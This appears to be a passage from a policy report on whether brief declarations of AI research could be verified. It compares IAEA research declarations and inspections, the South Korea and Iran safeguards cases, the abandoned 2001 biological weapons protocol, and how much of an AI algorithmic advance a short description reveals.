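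Such gaps would also weaken the case for keeping declarations brief. Short entries are enough for the IAEA partly because it can compare them with other entries and ask about anything that does not fit. A verifier would have much less to compare if the most advanced projects were missing, and neither the British nor the American protocol shows how to persuade a leading power to declare them.

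## What can inspectors do with so little, and how do they ask for more?

IAEA inspectors use a research entry mainly to decide what to ask next. They compare it with everything else the agency knows about the country, ask the government to explain whatever does not fit, and may visit the laboratory if the explanation is not good enough. In South Korea in 2004, work on the first declaration helped reveal secret experiments. In Iran, inspectors learned of undeclared centrifuge research from other sources, a few months before the first declaration arrived.

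### From an entry to a question

In the IAEA's sample declaration, Ruritania's entry on its laser project places the work in building RA-18 and refers to a separate list of buildings on the same nuclear site. That list describes RA-18 as an enrichment development centre with a single floor of 1,070 square metres. Workers there also manufacture centrifuges, and the laboratory behind the laser project leases about a third of the space. An inspector can tell from the two entries that the laser team has at most about 360 square metres and that its neighbours work on another way of enriching uranium.

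The agency can also check declarations against trade reports. Every quarter, states report their exports of listed nuclear equipment, including where the buyer intends to use it, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. If another country reported sending enrichment lasers to RA-18 a year before Ruritania's project supposedly began, the agency could spot the inconsistency from its Vienna headquarters and pursue it. But the list covers many items only if they were especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, so an ordinary commercial laser might never appear in these reports.

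The agency also compares entries with information the state did not supply, such as evidence of purchases abroad and the results of environmental sampling. Inspectors take these samples from air, soil, water or surfaces, and laboratories test them for traces of nuclear material.

When a declaration is unclear, Article 2.c of the protocol lets the agency ask the state to amplify or clarify it, as far as safeguards require. According to the IAEA's guidelines, the agency does this routinely. It might ask Ruritania why the engineering study was due to finish a year before the feasibility study, or who was paying for the work. A request for the laser wavelengths would be harder to justify. The protocol sets no deadline for an answer, but the agency indicates how urgent the request is. The answer becomes a new numbered declaration that refers back to the old entry, so the state commits itself in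 writing each time it adds something.

The agency can also ask about places the state has not declared, if they might be connected with a nuclear site. In the IAEA's samples, it asks about some buildings near Ruritania's site on 25 March 2002, and Ruritania answers on 28 April. One of the buildings is a private factory 2.4 kilometres down the road that makes precision machine tools. The answer is again short, but it covers a subject the agency chose.

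If the state's answer conflicts with other evidence, Article 4.d requires the agency to give the state a chance to resolve the inconsistency before drawing any conclusions. The agency does this before it asks for a visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. The rule protects an honest state that has made a clerical error, like the outdated sentence in the British sample declaration, but it also gives a state that is hiding something some time to prepare a false explanation.

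### Visiting the laboratory

Complementary access is the IAEA's right under the protocol to visit places beyond its routine inspection points. Article 4.a forbids the agency to use this right "mechanistically or systematically", so it cannot simply visit every site in the list of research entries. The model protocol's rules also depend on where the research takes place.

| Place | When the agency may visit | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do |
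|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Selectively, to check that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity | 24 hours; two hours if combined with an inspection or design check there, or less in exceptional circumstances | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| A declared research location elsewhere | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine relevant production and shipping records |
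| Any other location the agency specifies | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the matter |

The two phases of Ruritania's laser project may fall under different rules. Phase I takes place at RA-18, which is on a nuclear site, so inspectors could choose it without having found anything wrong. Phase II takes place at the laboratory's headquarters, and its entry does not mention a nuclear site. If the headquarters is outside a nuclear site, the agency needs a question to resolve before it can go there. Even then, if Ruritania is unable to provide access, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "through other means". The same weaker rule applies to university and company laboratories outside nuclear sites.

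The agency must give written notice, with its reasons and the activities it plans. The state's officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they don't delay them. The list of permitted activities doesn't include reading laboratory notebooks or interviewing scientists, but the agency can use other objective methods that its Board has approved. In practice, South Korea and Iran both let inspectors interview scientists once an investigation was under way.

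A state can ask for managed access under Article 7, but the arrangements must still let inspectors give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared. Ruritania says, for example, that it would have to shroud some of the equipment during a visit to the machine-tool factory. In the laser laboratory, staff might cover the optics and let inspectors swipe the chamber where uranium would have been. Inspectors could then find out whether anyone had used uranium there, but not how the laser worked.

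Agreeing on the arrangements can take time. In April 2004, the IAEA and Iran could not agree on terms for visiting three centrifuge workshops belonging to Iran's Defence Industries Organization. They reached agreement in May, and inspectors had visited two of the workshops by 1 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2004). The visits were meant to check that Iran had stopped making centrifuge parts, but a dispute over a research laboratory could cause a similar delay.

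### Why a missing entry is evidence

Once a state has a duty to declare rotor research, leaving a rotor laboratory out of its declaration amounts to claiming that the laboratory does not exist. Without that duty, inspectors can infer nothing from the omission.

If a state has a duty to declare its research, an omission can be evidence of a secret programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors find an undeclared rotor laboratory. A state with nothing to hide might omit such a laboratory by mistake one time in 20, while a state with a secret enrichment programme might omit it four times in five. The omission is then 16 times as likely from a state with a secret programme. An inspector who had put the odds of a secret programme at 1 to 50 should now put them at 16 to 50, a probability of about 24%. Without a duty to declare, both kinds of state would usually leave the laboratory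 undeclared, so the omission would hardly change the odds.

The result depends heavily on how often honest states make mistakes. If they would leave out such a laboratory 40% of the time because they thought its work was basic science, a state with a secret programme would be only twice as likely as an honest one to leave it out. A clear definition of what states must declare can therefore help the inspector more than a longer description of each project.

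Inspectors can also detect a false statement when later evidence contradicts it. In February 2003, Iran told the IAEA that it had started its centrifuge research in 1997, using published information, computer modelling and tests without nuclear material. The IAEA's enrichment experts saw the plant Iran was building at Natanz and concluded that nobody could have reached that level by those methods (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, November 2004). They could tell that Iran had left out some research, though they did not know what it was. In August 2003, Iran said that the programme had begun in 1985 and that it had received centrifuge drawings from abroad around 1987. In October it admitted testing centrifuges with uranium.

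### The traces that research leaves

This kind of reasoning works because enrichment and reprocessing eventually need nuclear material, specialised equipment and buildings. A plant is much harder to hide than a calculation, and even a small experiment with plutonium can contaminate a room for years.

In November 1997, the IAEA found two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the hot cells of a research reactor in Seoul. Hot cells are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), nothing South Korea had declared could explain the particles. The agency treated the result with caution because it was still fairly new to sampling in hot cells. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. Further samples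 confirmed the finding in October 2003. In March 2004, more than six years after the first finding, South Korea explained that scientists had separated plutonium at the reactor in 1982, so the traces had lasted for 15 years.

A particle shows that nuclear material was present, but not necessarily who made it or where. The IAEA took about 300 environmental samples at places connected with Iran's centrifuges. Some contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock, and Iran blamed contaminated parts from abroad. By November 2004, the agency thought the data tended on balance to support Iran's explanation for much of the contamination, but it was still investigating other possibilities.

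Traces are also poor evidence of purpose. Inspectors noticed in Iranian reactor records that scientists had irradiated bismuth, which produces polonium-210. Polonium-210 can power a nuclear battery or help start the chain reaction in some nuclear weapons. Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to declare the bismuth, because bismuth is not nuclear material. Iranian officials said the work was for batteries, but they had few records left to prove it. The IAEA's experts did not find their explanation detailed enough.

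A new AI training method leaves no physical trace comparable to a plutonium particle, and a small test of it may need only computers that the laboratory already uses for other work. An AI verifier that received entries as brief as those in nuclear declarations would need other evidence to compare them with.

### South Korea's laser experiments

The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon in December 2002 and again in April 2003, well before South Korea made its first declaration under the protocol. The protocol was not yet in force there, and South Korea refused both times. After the protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, inspectors visited the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its declaration. It also still insisted that its laser enrichment research used no nuclear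 material. Refusing the samples had some logic, since much of the access under the protocol depends on which places the state has declared.

On 23 August 2004, South Korea admitted that scientists at the institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The enrichment averaged 10.2% and peaked at 77%, whereas most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%. Inspectors arrived a week later. Their preliminary samples also averaged about 10%, and the agency confirmed that the experiments were laboratory-scale.

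The first account was incomplete even on the laser work. It described three experiments in January and February 2000. The agency later dated the enrichment experiments to January, February and May, and counted at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000. South Korea said that about 14 scientists had taken part and that only the institute's president had authorised the work.

A general description of laser research did not expose these experiments. They used uranium, so South Korea should have reported them under its old safeguards agreement, and the protocol's item on research without nuclear material did not cover them. It is unclear whether the admission was part of the declaration. The agency's report to its Board describes the admission as made "in" the declaration in one paragraph and "in connection with" it in another. According to an IAEA (2004) public statement, South Korea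 disclosed the experiments during discussions about its declarations.

The duty to declare probably still helped. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute did not tell the responsible ministry about the experiments until late June 2004, when the protocol had been in force for four months and the first declaration was nearly due. A government preparing a declaration has a reason to question its laboratories, and scientists have more reason to answer honestly if they expect inspectors to take swipe samples from their equipment soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the declaration may have prompted the confession, but doesn't prove it.

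Other hidden work came out in other ways, as the agency's report shows.

| Undeclared work | Scale | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment, 2000 | About 200 milligrams of enriched uranium | South Korea's admission around its first declaration, after earlier requests to visit |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | Less than 40 milligrams of plutonium in solution, by South Korea's estimate | Environmental samples |
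| Chemical enrichment, 1979–1981 | 700 grams of uranium oxide as feed; barely enriched product | An IAEA enquiry based on openly available information |
| Production of uranium metal, mainly in the 1980s | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal | Partly the agency's inspections after the August declaration |

The IAEA did not consider the quantities significant, but it called the nature of the work and the failure to report it a matter of serious concern. It found no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board ended its discussion of the case on 26 November (IAEA 2004).

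### Iran's P-2 centrifuge

The IAEA's Board had demanded a full account of Iran's enrichment programme, and on 21 October 2003 Iran replied with a letter that it described as giving the full scope of its nuclear activities. The letter covered an older centrifuge, the P-1, but left out research on a more advanced design, the P-2. It was not a declaration under the Additional Protocol, which Iran signed only in December.

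The agency came to suspect that Iran had P-2 centrifuge drawings after talking to former Iranian officials and doing verification work elsewhere, according to the February edition of the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). It asked Iran about the drawings in early January 2004, and Iran acknowledged them on 20 January. Iran's Atomic Energy Organization had hired a private company in Tehran to develop the centrifuge. The owner told inspectors that the company had made seven rotors and tested them mechanically without nuclear material.

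Iranian officials first said they had left the work out of the letter because they were short of time. In February, they argued that the letter had not specifically mentioned the P-1 either, although the agency pointed out that it contained details of that centrifuge. They also said that only the Additional Protocol required them to report the P-2 research.

The last argument was a plausible reading of the safeguards agreement, because it was the protocol that added research on rotors without nuclear material to a state's reporting duties. But the argument was a poor excuse for omitting the research from a letter that was supposed to be complete. The agency also noted that the P-2 equipment had gone to the same company where Iran had hidden P-1 equipment from inspectors in 2003.

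Hassan Rowhani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, went further and said that Iran was conducting other nuclear research that it had not reported and saw no need to report, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). According to The Irish Times' *Iranian 'omissions' a UN concern*, Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, called the P-2 omission a "setback" to Iran's stated policy of transparency.

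Inspectors had to keep asking about the P-2 even after Iran admitted to the research. Iran first dated the company's contract to 1999 or 2000, then to early 2002. It first said it had made all the components at the company's workshop, but later acknowledged that it had imported some magnets and made the rotors at a Defence Industries Organization site. The company's owner had also asked a European dealer about 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 centrifuges, a surprising number for a project with seven rotors. He said he had also hinted at larger orders to interest the supplier.

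In its June report, the IAEA wrote that some of the P-2 information was still "changing or contradictory". A correction 17 days later said instead that the information had in some cases been incomplete and still lacked "the necessary clarity". Iran handed over a copy of the contract in October. The contract and an accompanying report appeared to confirm Iran's description of the company's work, but the agency was still not satisfied that Iran had done nothing with the drawings between 1995 and 2002.

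No research declaration helped to uncover the P-2 work, because Iran submitted its first declarations under the protocol on 21 May 2004, four months after admitting to the work. If the protocol had been in force when the contract began in early 2002, Iran would have had to declare the project by 15 May 2003, and omitting it would itself have breached the protocol. Iran included future P-2 research in its protocol declarations, even though it said all such work had stopped. The declarations gave the agency a written plan to compare with whatever Iran did next.

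Events after a smaller omission followed the protocol's intended sequence more closely. During complementary access at Karaj in December 2003, inspectors saw two mass spectrometers, instruments that measure the proportions of different isotopes, that were missing from the October letter. Iran acknowledged using them to analyse samples for its laser enrichment programme. The agency then asked for clarification, and Iran sent more information on 5 January 2004. Environmental samples from the instruments contained no uranium particles, and the laboratory became part of a facility under safeguards.

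### How the IAEA protects what it learns

Article 15 of the protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include rules for handling information, conditions of employment that bind staff to protect it, and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. States can also reject a proposed inspector, or later ask the agency to withdraw one they had accepted.

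Under the IAEA's 2004 guidelines, a state could send its declarations to the agency on a disk in a diplomatic pouch or as an encrypted email attachment. Each operations division used a single pair of encryption keys for all the states that sent it declarations, and the staff who decrypted the files kept the passphrase. This was convenient, but anyone who stole the private key and passphrase could have read any declaration they intercepted on its way to that division. If the passphrase leaked, the agency would replace the keys and warn the states immediately.

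The documented leaks from this period concern the agency's reports to its Board. The February report on Iran was restricted, but VOA's *Iran Failed to Declare Sensitive Nuclear Technology, says IAEA* (2004) publicly described its findings the day it was dated. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, reproduced a speech by ElBaradei (2004), *'[A] matter of serious concern'* and noted that the agency's September report on Iran had been "widely leaked" before the Board met.

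These reports can contain more about a method than a research entry would. The February report on Iran explains that the contractor doubted Iran could make the P-2 design's steel rotor, which had flexible joints called bellows, and chose a shorter carbon composite one instead. That might suggest to another country a way around the same difficulty, though it would not explain how to make the rotor. The Board also publishes some reports itself, including the November report on Iran, which it released two weeks after the report's date. That report repeats this information and mentions the P-2 plans in Iran's protocol declarations. Once a declaration becomes part of a dispute, the agency has to tell the Board enough to explain the dispute, and some confidential information is likely to spread.

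### Is the duty to declare research too weak?

A state that has not brought the protocol into force can leave research that involves no nuclear material out of its declarations, as Iran argued that it had. A state that has brought it into force still makes the first judgement about what counts as relevant research. Outside nuclear sites, inspectors need a specific question before they can visit, and even then the state may offer something other than access. The IAEA acknowledged in its June report on Iran that activities such as making centrifuge components are "inherently difficult to verify".

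The agency replied in the same report that inspectors could check the declared workshops more intensively, but that they should weigh the cost against the benefit. The Secretariat had defended short declarations in much the same way in 1996.

This argument supports short entries better than it supports the limits on what states must declare and where inspectors may go. In both South Korea and Iran, the main problem was that inspectors had not been told about the work at all. Requiring ten pages on each project would have burdened honest laboratories and exposed more of their methods, but it would not have made Iran disclose its P-2 centrifuge work. Wider membership of the protocol and firmer rights to visit laboratories outside nuclear sites would have addressed the problem more directly.

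## What happened when states were asked to declare biological research?

States have exchanged declarations about biological research since 1987, but no inspector has the right to check them, and many governments don't submit them. In the 1990s negotiators tried to make the declarations compulsory and to add visits. The United States rejected their draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put commercial and defence secrets at risk without catching anyone who cheated.

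Coarse declarations are harder to make work for biology than for nuclear research. A small team in an ordinary laboratory can do work that matters for a weapon, and much of that work is dual-use, meaning that the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or prepare an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, therefore bans developing, producing or keeping microbes and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, rather than banning particular microbes or machines. Under the convention, which has no inspectors, a state may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

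### Returns that nobody may check

The convention's members agreed in 1986 to send each other information every year, and they widened the exchange in 1991. They call these reports confidence-building measures.

One form covers research centres with maximum containment laboratories, the sealed rooms where scientists handle the most dangerous microbes. The state gives each centre's name, address and sources of funding, the size of the sealed laboratories, and a general description of the work, including the types of microbe or toxin. Another form covers national biodefence programmes, which develop protection against biological attack. The state gives the programme's aims, funding and main lines of research and, for each biodefence laboratory, the floor area, the number of staff, a list of recent publications and a brief description of the work. A state gives more facts about an institution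 on these forms than in a nuclear research declaration, but it describes the science about as briefly.

The United Kingdom publishes its returns, which include an entry for the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. The entry gives the amount of high-containment space, the number of staff and the kinds of microbe they study. It does not include details of how the experiments work or which threats British troops are poorly protected against. It lists papers that describe some methods, but only those the laboratory has already chosen to publish. A government could fill in the same form while hiding a weapons project.

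In most years, fewer than half of the convention's members have sent in a return. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, call the returns "variable and patchy" and add that each state interprets the questions for itself and that the convention provides no way to clear up doubts about an answer. An analysis published by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, describes a "poor record of compliance" with the voluntary declarations. Both sources were arguing for compulsory declarations, so they had a reason to stress the weakness of voluntary ones, but the low turnout supports their criticism.

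Higher participation would not have made the declarations reliable. The Soviet Union took part from the start while running a very large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992.

Low turnout also makes a missing return very weak evidence of a secret programme. If honest states skip the exchange half the time, a state with a secret programme that never submits a return is only twice as likely to skip it. The equivalent ratio for the undeclared rotor laboratory in the earlier example was 16 to one.

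### The draft protocol of 2001

In September 1994 the convention's members agreed to negotiate a stronger system, and talks on a legally binding protocol began in Geneva the next year. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that by early 2001 the working text still contained around 1,400 square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On 30 March the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a complete 210-page compromise text.

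Tóth's text would require a state to declare its past weapons and defence programmes once and its current activities every year by 30 April. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes what would trigger an annual declaration.

| Activity or facility | Condition for declaring it |
|---|---|
| National biodefence | The programme as a whole, plus laboratories above certain sizes |
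| Maximum containment laboratory | Its existence |
| High containment laboratory | More than 100 square metres, and it made vaccines or certain other products, or genetically modified a listed microbe or toxin |
| Containment laboratory for plant diseases | More than 100 square metres |
| Work with listed microbes or toxins | Certain production equipment, genetic engineering or work with aerosols |
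| Production of vaccines, microorganisms or biological pest controls | Specified circumstances |

Most of these conditions concern things a visitor could see or count. The nuclear protocol relies much more on the purpose of the research. Purpose would have been a poor test in biology, because a state working on a weapon would say it was working on a defence.

The size limits for biodefence laboratories were the most contested. A state would have to fully declare a laboratory that studied subjects such as virulence or aerosols if the work took 15 person-years or employed more than 15 people. A state with fewer than ten laboratories of that size could declare only the largest, as long as they accounted for 80% of the effort. Smaller laboratories with more than two staff would go on a list with little detail and no follow-up. The United States had pressed to declare fewer biodefence sites in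 full, while France wanted the declarations to go further. The analysis published by the Arms Control Association called the exempted sites the draft's "most serious defect".

A state that was six months late with an annual declaration would lose access to other states' declarations, and further penalties could follow. Losing access would put pressure on governments that wanted to read those declarations, but little on those that didn't.

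The protocol would also have created an organisation to visit declared sites. It could make up to 120 visits a year, including 60 to 90 to sites chosen at random. No country would receive more than seven random visits a year. Pearson and colleagues assumed that states would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide. If every site were equally likely to be chosen, then even with 90 random visits a year, each site would receive one about every 28 years on average and have about a 31% chance of at least one in ten years.

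The host government would decide what the visitors saw. According to Rissanen, they could not comment in their final report on requests the host had refused. The stated purpose of a random visit was to increase confidence that a declaration was consistent with the site's activities. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Norway also wanted visits to make declarations more accurate.

If someone doubted a declaration, the state would have 30 days to answer in writing, and meetings would follow. If these did not resolve the doubt and the state offered no visit, the organisation's executive council could order one, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. But if the doubt concerned a site missing from the declaration, the state could choose ordinary consultations instead. The draft was therefore more lenient about undeclared sites, although they would be the most likely place for a hidden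 programme. Other members could still request a full investigation of a facility, which needed a simple majority on the council.

### Confidentiality, and who would read the entries

The draft contained elaborate rules to protect secrets. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces them as they stood in February 2000. The organisation could ask only for information it needed. Each state would classify its own information, and the organisation would have to respect the classification. A country would have 30 days to object before an employee was cleared to see confidential material about it. The organisation would record every access to a confidential file and keep the record for ten years. Staff would sign secrecy agreements with no end date, and a special commission would settle disputes about leaks.

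The same rules entitled every member state to receive the other members' declarations. Governments had to protect any information the declaring state had classified, but they could read it. Unlike a nuclear declaration, a biological one would have gone directly to a state's rivals, so the state would have had to write each entry knowing that its most hostile rival could read it. The rules therefore gave up much of the protection that Coe and Vaynman expect from a third-party verifier.

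There was a case for sharing declarations, though. John Gee, deputy head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, said in 1999 that letting governments read one another's chemical declarations had been a great success. Pearson and colleagues quote him as saying that governments previously had only press reports and intelligence estimates. But these declarations are compulsory and inspectors check many of the sites, so Gee's experience is weak evidence of how well declarations work on their own.

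### Why the United States rejected the draft

More than 50 states had spoken in favour of concluding the talks on the basis of Tóth's text by the time the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, spoke on 25 July 2001. He said that the United States could not support the draft even with changes (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the United States also rejected further efforts to negotiate an agreement of this kind.

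Mahley's most general objection was that nobody could draw up a useful list of sites. The United States alone had thousands of potentially relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. He contrasted this with the chemical industry, where weapons ingredients are toxic and corrosive and so need recognisable plants. If inspectors found such a plant that a state had not declared, they would have reason to question the omission, whereas an undeclared biological laboratory would not stand out in the same way.

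He also argued that random visits to a partial list would mostly take place in countries unlikely to be building biological weapons, and could still do damage there. A factory's total capacity shows the size of its market and its potential profit, and the ordinary arrangement of its equipment may make it more efficient than its competitors. A company could cover sensitive items during a visit, but visitors might infer the secret from what remained visible, and a rival government could present the covering as a sign of guilt.

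Mahley described a dilemma over which biodefence laboratories states should have to declare. If the draft exempted many laboratories, a state could hide weapons work in one of them without breaking any reporting rule, but if it covered every laboratory, the United States would have to expose much of its own defensive work. He said the United States had the most to lose because its biodefence programme was the most extensive that any participant had described.

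### The defenders' reply

Pearson, Dando and Sims, who had followed the negotiations closely from British universities, answered the speech point by point. They said that the draft was never meant to list every laboratory that might matter, only the most relevant. National surveys had found 30 to 50 sites to declare in Canada, about 40 in Italy and a total of 50 in the five Nordic countries. These figures are a good answer to the worry that the list would be unmanageable, but they do not show that a secret programme would be at one of the listed sites.

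Pearson and colleagues say practice visits showed minimal risk to commercial secrets, citing eleven reports of visits between 1996 and 2000. The visits took place at vaccine plants, pharmaceutical sites and two biodefence facilities, in Spain and Australia. This evidence is useful but narrow, because willing governments held the visits on their own territory. The visits tested whether a cooperative host could protect its secrets, not whether visitors could find something a host wanted to hide.

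Pearson and colleagues also used Mahley's own testimony against him. In September 2000 he had told Congress that the United States had not lost sensitive military or commercial information through chemical weapons inspections, and he was confident that it could achieve equal protection in biology by the time a protocol was in place. They added that the US Food and Drug Administration already carried out about 22,000 inspections a year, so seven more short visits would hardly burden American industry.

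The main disagreement was about what a visit could achieve if the host controlled access. A government that can keep visitors out of a company's fermentation hall can also keep them out of a weapons laboratory. Pearson and colleagues replied that a cheat could never be sure visitors would miss an inconsistency. They argued that the United States should have compared the draft with the convention alone, which provided only voluntary returns and no procedure for questioning them. They also thought a state planning biological weapons would probably stay out of the protocol, and took this as a sign that the protocol would deter cheats. The same prediction also partly supports Mahley's complaint that most visits would go to innocent countries.

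Besides American opposition, the protocol faced a dispute over export controls. China and Iran, among others, wanted it to replace the controls that a group of mainly Western states applied to biological equipment, and Tóth reported in May that positions were still "very far apart". According to Tucker's review, *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, Jez Littlewood judges in his history of the talks that the protocol was further from completion and weaker than some of its supporters claimed, but stronger than its detractors claimed. No state ever operated the system, so nobody can say how many secrets it would have leaked or whether it would have caught anyone.

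### Where the talks stand in 2026

The convention's members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) find it hard not to conclude that two decades have been wasted. Dando writes as a disappointed supporter, having co-written the reply to Mahley.

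The group works by consensus, and its topics include the confidence-building measures and verification. At its session of 17–21 August 2026, it settled the confidence-building measures section of its draft report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, by the end of the month. However, the nearly finished text on verification lists what future discussions might cover and does not create any inspections.

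All of this agreement is provisional until the group adopts the whole report. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions, and in August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". After the August session, the group had only five working days left, scheduled for 7–11 December. The report would then go to a conference of all the convention's members in 2027.

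### Is AI research more like biology or nuclear research?

Early AI research is more like biology than uranium enrichment. A few people can test an idea on equipment that thousands of other teams also use, and the same idea may be useful in both a permitted product and a restricted one. A list of every place where such work could happen would run into Mahley's problem. Tóth's size limits would not help much, since a group of five researchers can have a valuable algorithmic insight.

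Training the largest models has more in common with nuclear work. It takes thousands of AI chips and several months, as Baker and colleagues assume in their work on verification. A verifier could compare a declaration of such a project with chip purchases or a data centre's electricity use, much as the IAEA compares research entries with trade reports. But the verifier would learn about an idea only after the developer had decided to use it on a large scale.

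Stating the aim of AI research can give away the method more easily than it would in nuclear or biological research. In biodefence, a list of the microbes a country studies hints at the attacks it expects and perhaps at those it has neglected. Unlike an idea for training an AI model, a biological laboratory has cultures and equipment that visitors can sample, although finding a microbe that the laboratory may legally keep would prove little.

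An AI agreement that relied on voluntary, unchecked declarations would probably have the same problem as the biological returns. Developers and governments that wanted to be trusted would fill in the forms, but some honest ones would not bother, so a verifier could conclude very little from a missing entry. Making the declarations compulsory might raise the response rate, which would make missing entries more informative. The biological returns cannot show how much a legal duty would help on its own, because they have never been legally required or checked by inspectors.

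## How much of an algorithmic secret fits into a short description?

The idea behind an AI advance often fits into a sentence. But a rival who learns the idea may still lack the engineering details, the data and computing power to use it, or evidence that it works in large models. How much a rival gains from a short description depends on which of these it already has.

### The parts of an algorithmic secret

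A rule for dividing extra training compute between model size and training data fits into one sentence. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of the extra compute for a larger model and to increase the data more slowly. In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that the 2022 rule cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four in the largest models of the time.

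A laboratory that already trained large models could have acted on the rule without knowing anything else. But DeepMind's team trained more than 400 models to establish it, and OpenAI's researchers had missed it partly because their experiments were too small, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Without that evidence, anyone who guessed the better rule in 2020 would have had little reason to risk an expensive training run on it.

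Evidence is especially valuable when an idea's benefit changes with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer would have to test such an algorithm at many scales to learn its value, and the largest tests cost the most. If a declaration added the words "confirmed in large models", a rival would get much of that knowledge without running the tests.

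Engineering details are harder to pass on. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up one standard type of language model with an older training procedure once the model learned from more than 128 examples at a time. Another team had found settings that made the older procedure work almost as well as the usual one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with published recipes from 2019 to 2025. When they followed the recipe for GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a long paper, training became unstable on one collection of text.

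Some data secrets fit in a short description. OpenAI trained GPT-2 mostly on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and outsiders used that description to build a similar collection, OpenWebText. Other data can't be rebuilt from any description, such as a set of problems that a company paid experts to write. Compute is the hardest part to pass on, because a rival has to buy or rent it.

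### The transformer

Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017. The title of their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, comes close to stating the idea. Leading language models at the time, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), processed text one word at a time and kept a running memory of it. Some also used attention, which lets a model draw directly on the earlier words that matter. The Google researchers kept attention and dropped the word-by-word processing.

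Outsiders had the full method from the day of publication and did not have to reconstruct it from a hint. Even so, OpenAI did not release GPT-1, its first language model with this design, until June 2018. A shortage of equipment does not explain the delay. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments in the Google paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips.

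In 2017, neither Google nor outsiders had evidence of how the design would perform at much larger scale. The paper was mainly about translation. The design's wider value became much clearer in 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with several thousand times as much compute. A rival who had learned the idea from a leaked sentence in early 2017 would have known what to try, but not how valuable it would become.

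Many later ideas also took little compute to test. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. These figures count only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, and leave out failed attempts, most later tests at scale and everything that closed companies kept to themselves. The number of computing operations used per innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Still, a small team that learned one of these ideas could often have run a first test itself.

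### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, and that results kept improving with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

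The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, just over four months after the announcement, with a paper explaining the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DeepSeek as an example of a company that seemed to catch up within months with less training compute.

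OpenAI had said little about its method, but it had told competitors that reinforcement learning worked and that more of it worked better. Nobody can say how much time this saved DeepSeek, which had already published its own reinforcement learning algorithm for mathematics in February 2024. DeepSeek still had a good deal of searching to do after the announcement. Its paper describes two other approaches that failed: scoring each step of reasoning and exploring a tree of possible steps.

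The timing may have depended more on the state of the field than on any secret. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to solve some problems unaided, which gave the training something to reward. If he is right, every developer with a strong model was close to the same discovery, and what they learned from the news about o1 was mainly that the method was ready to use.

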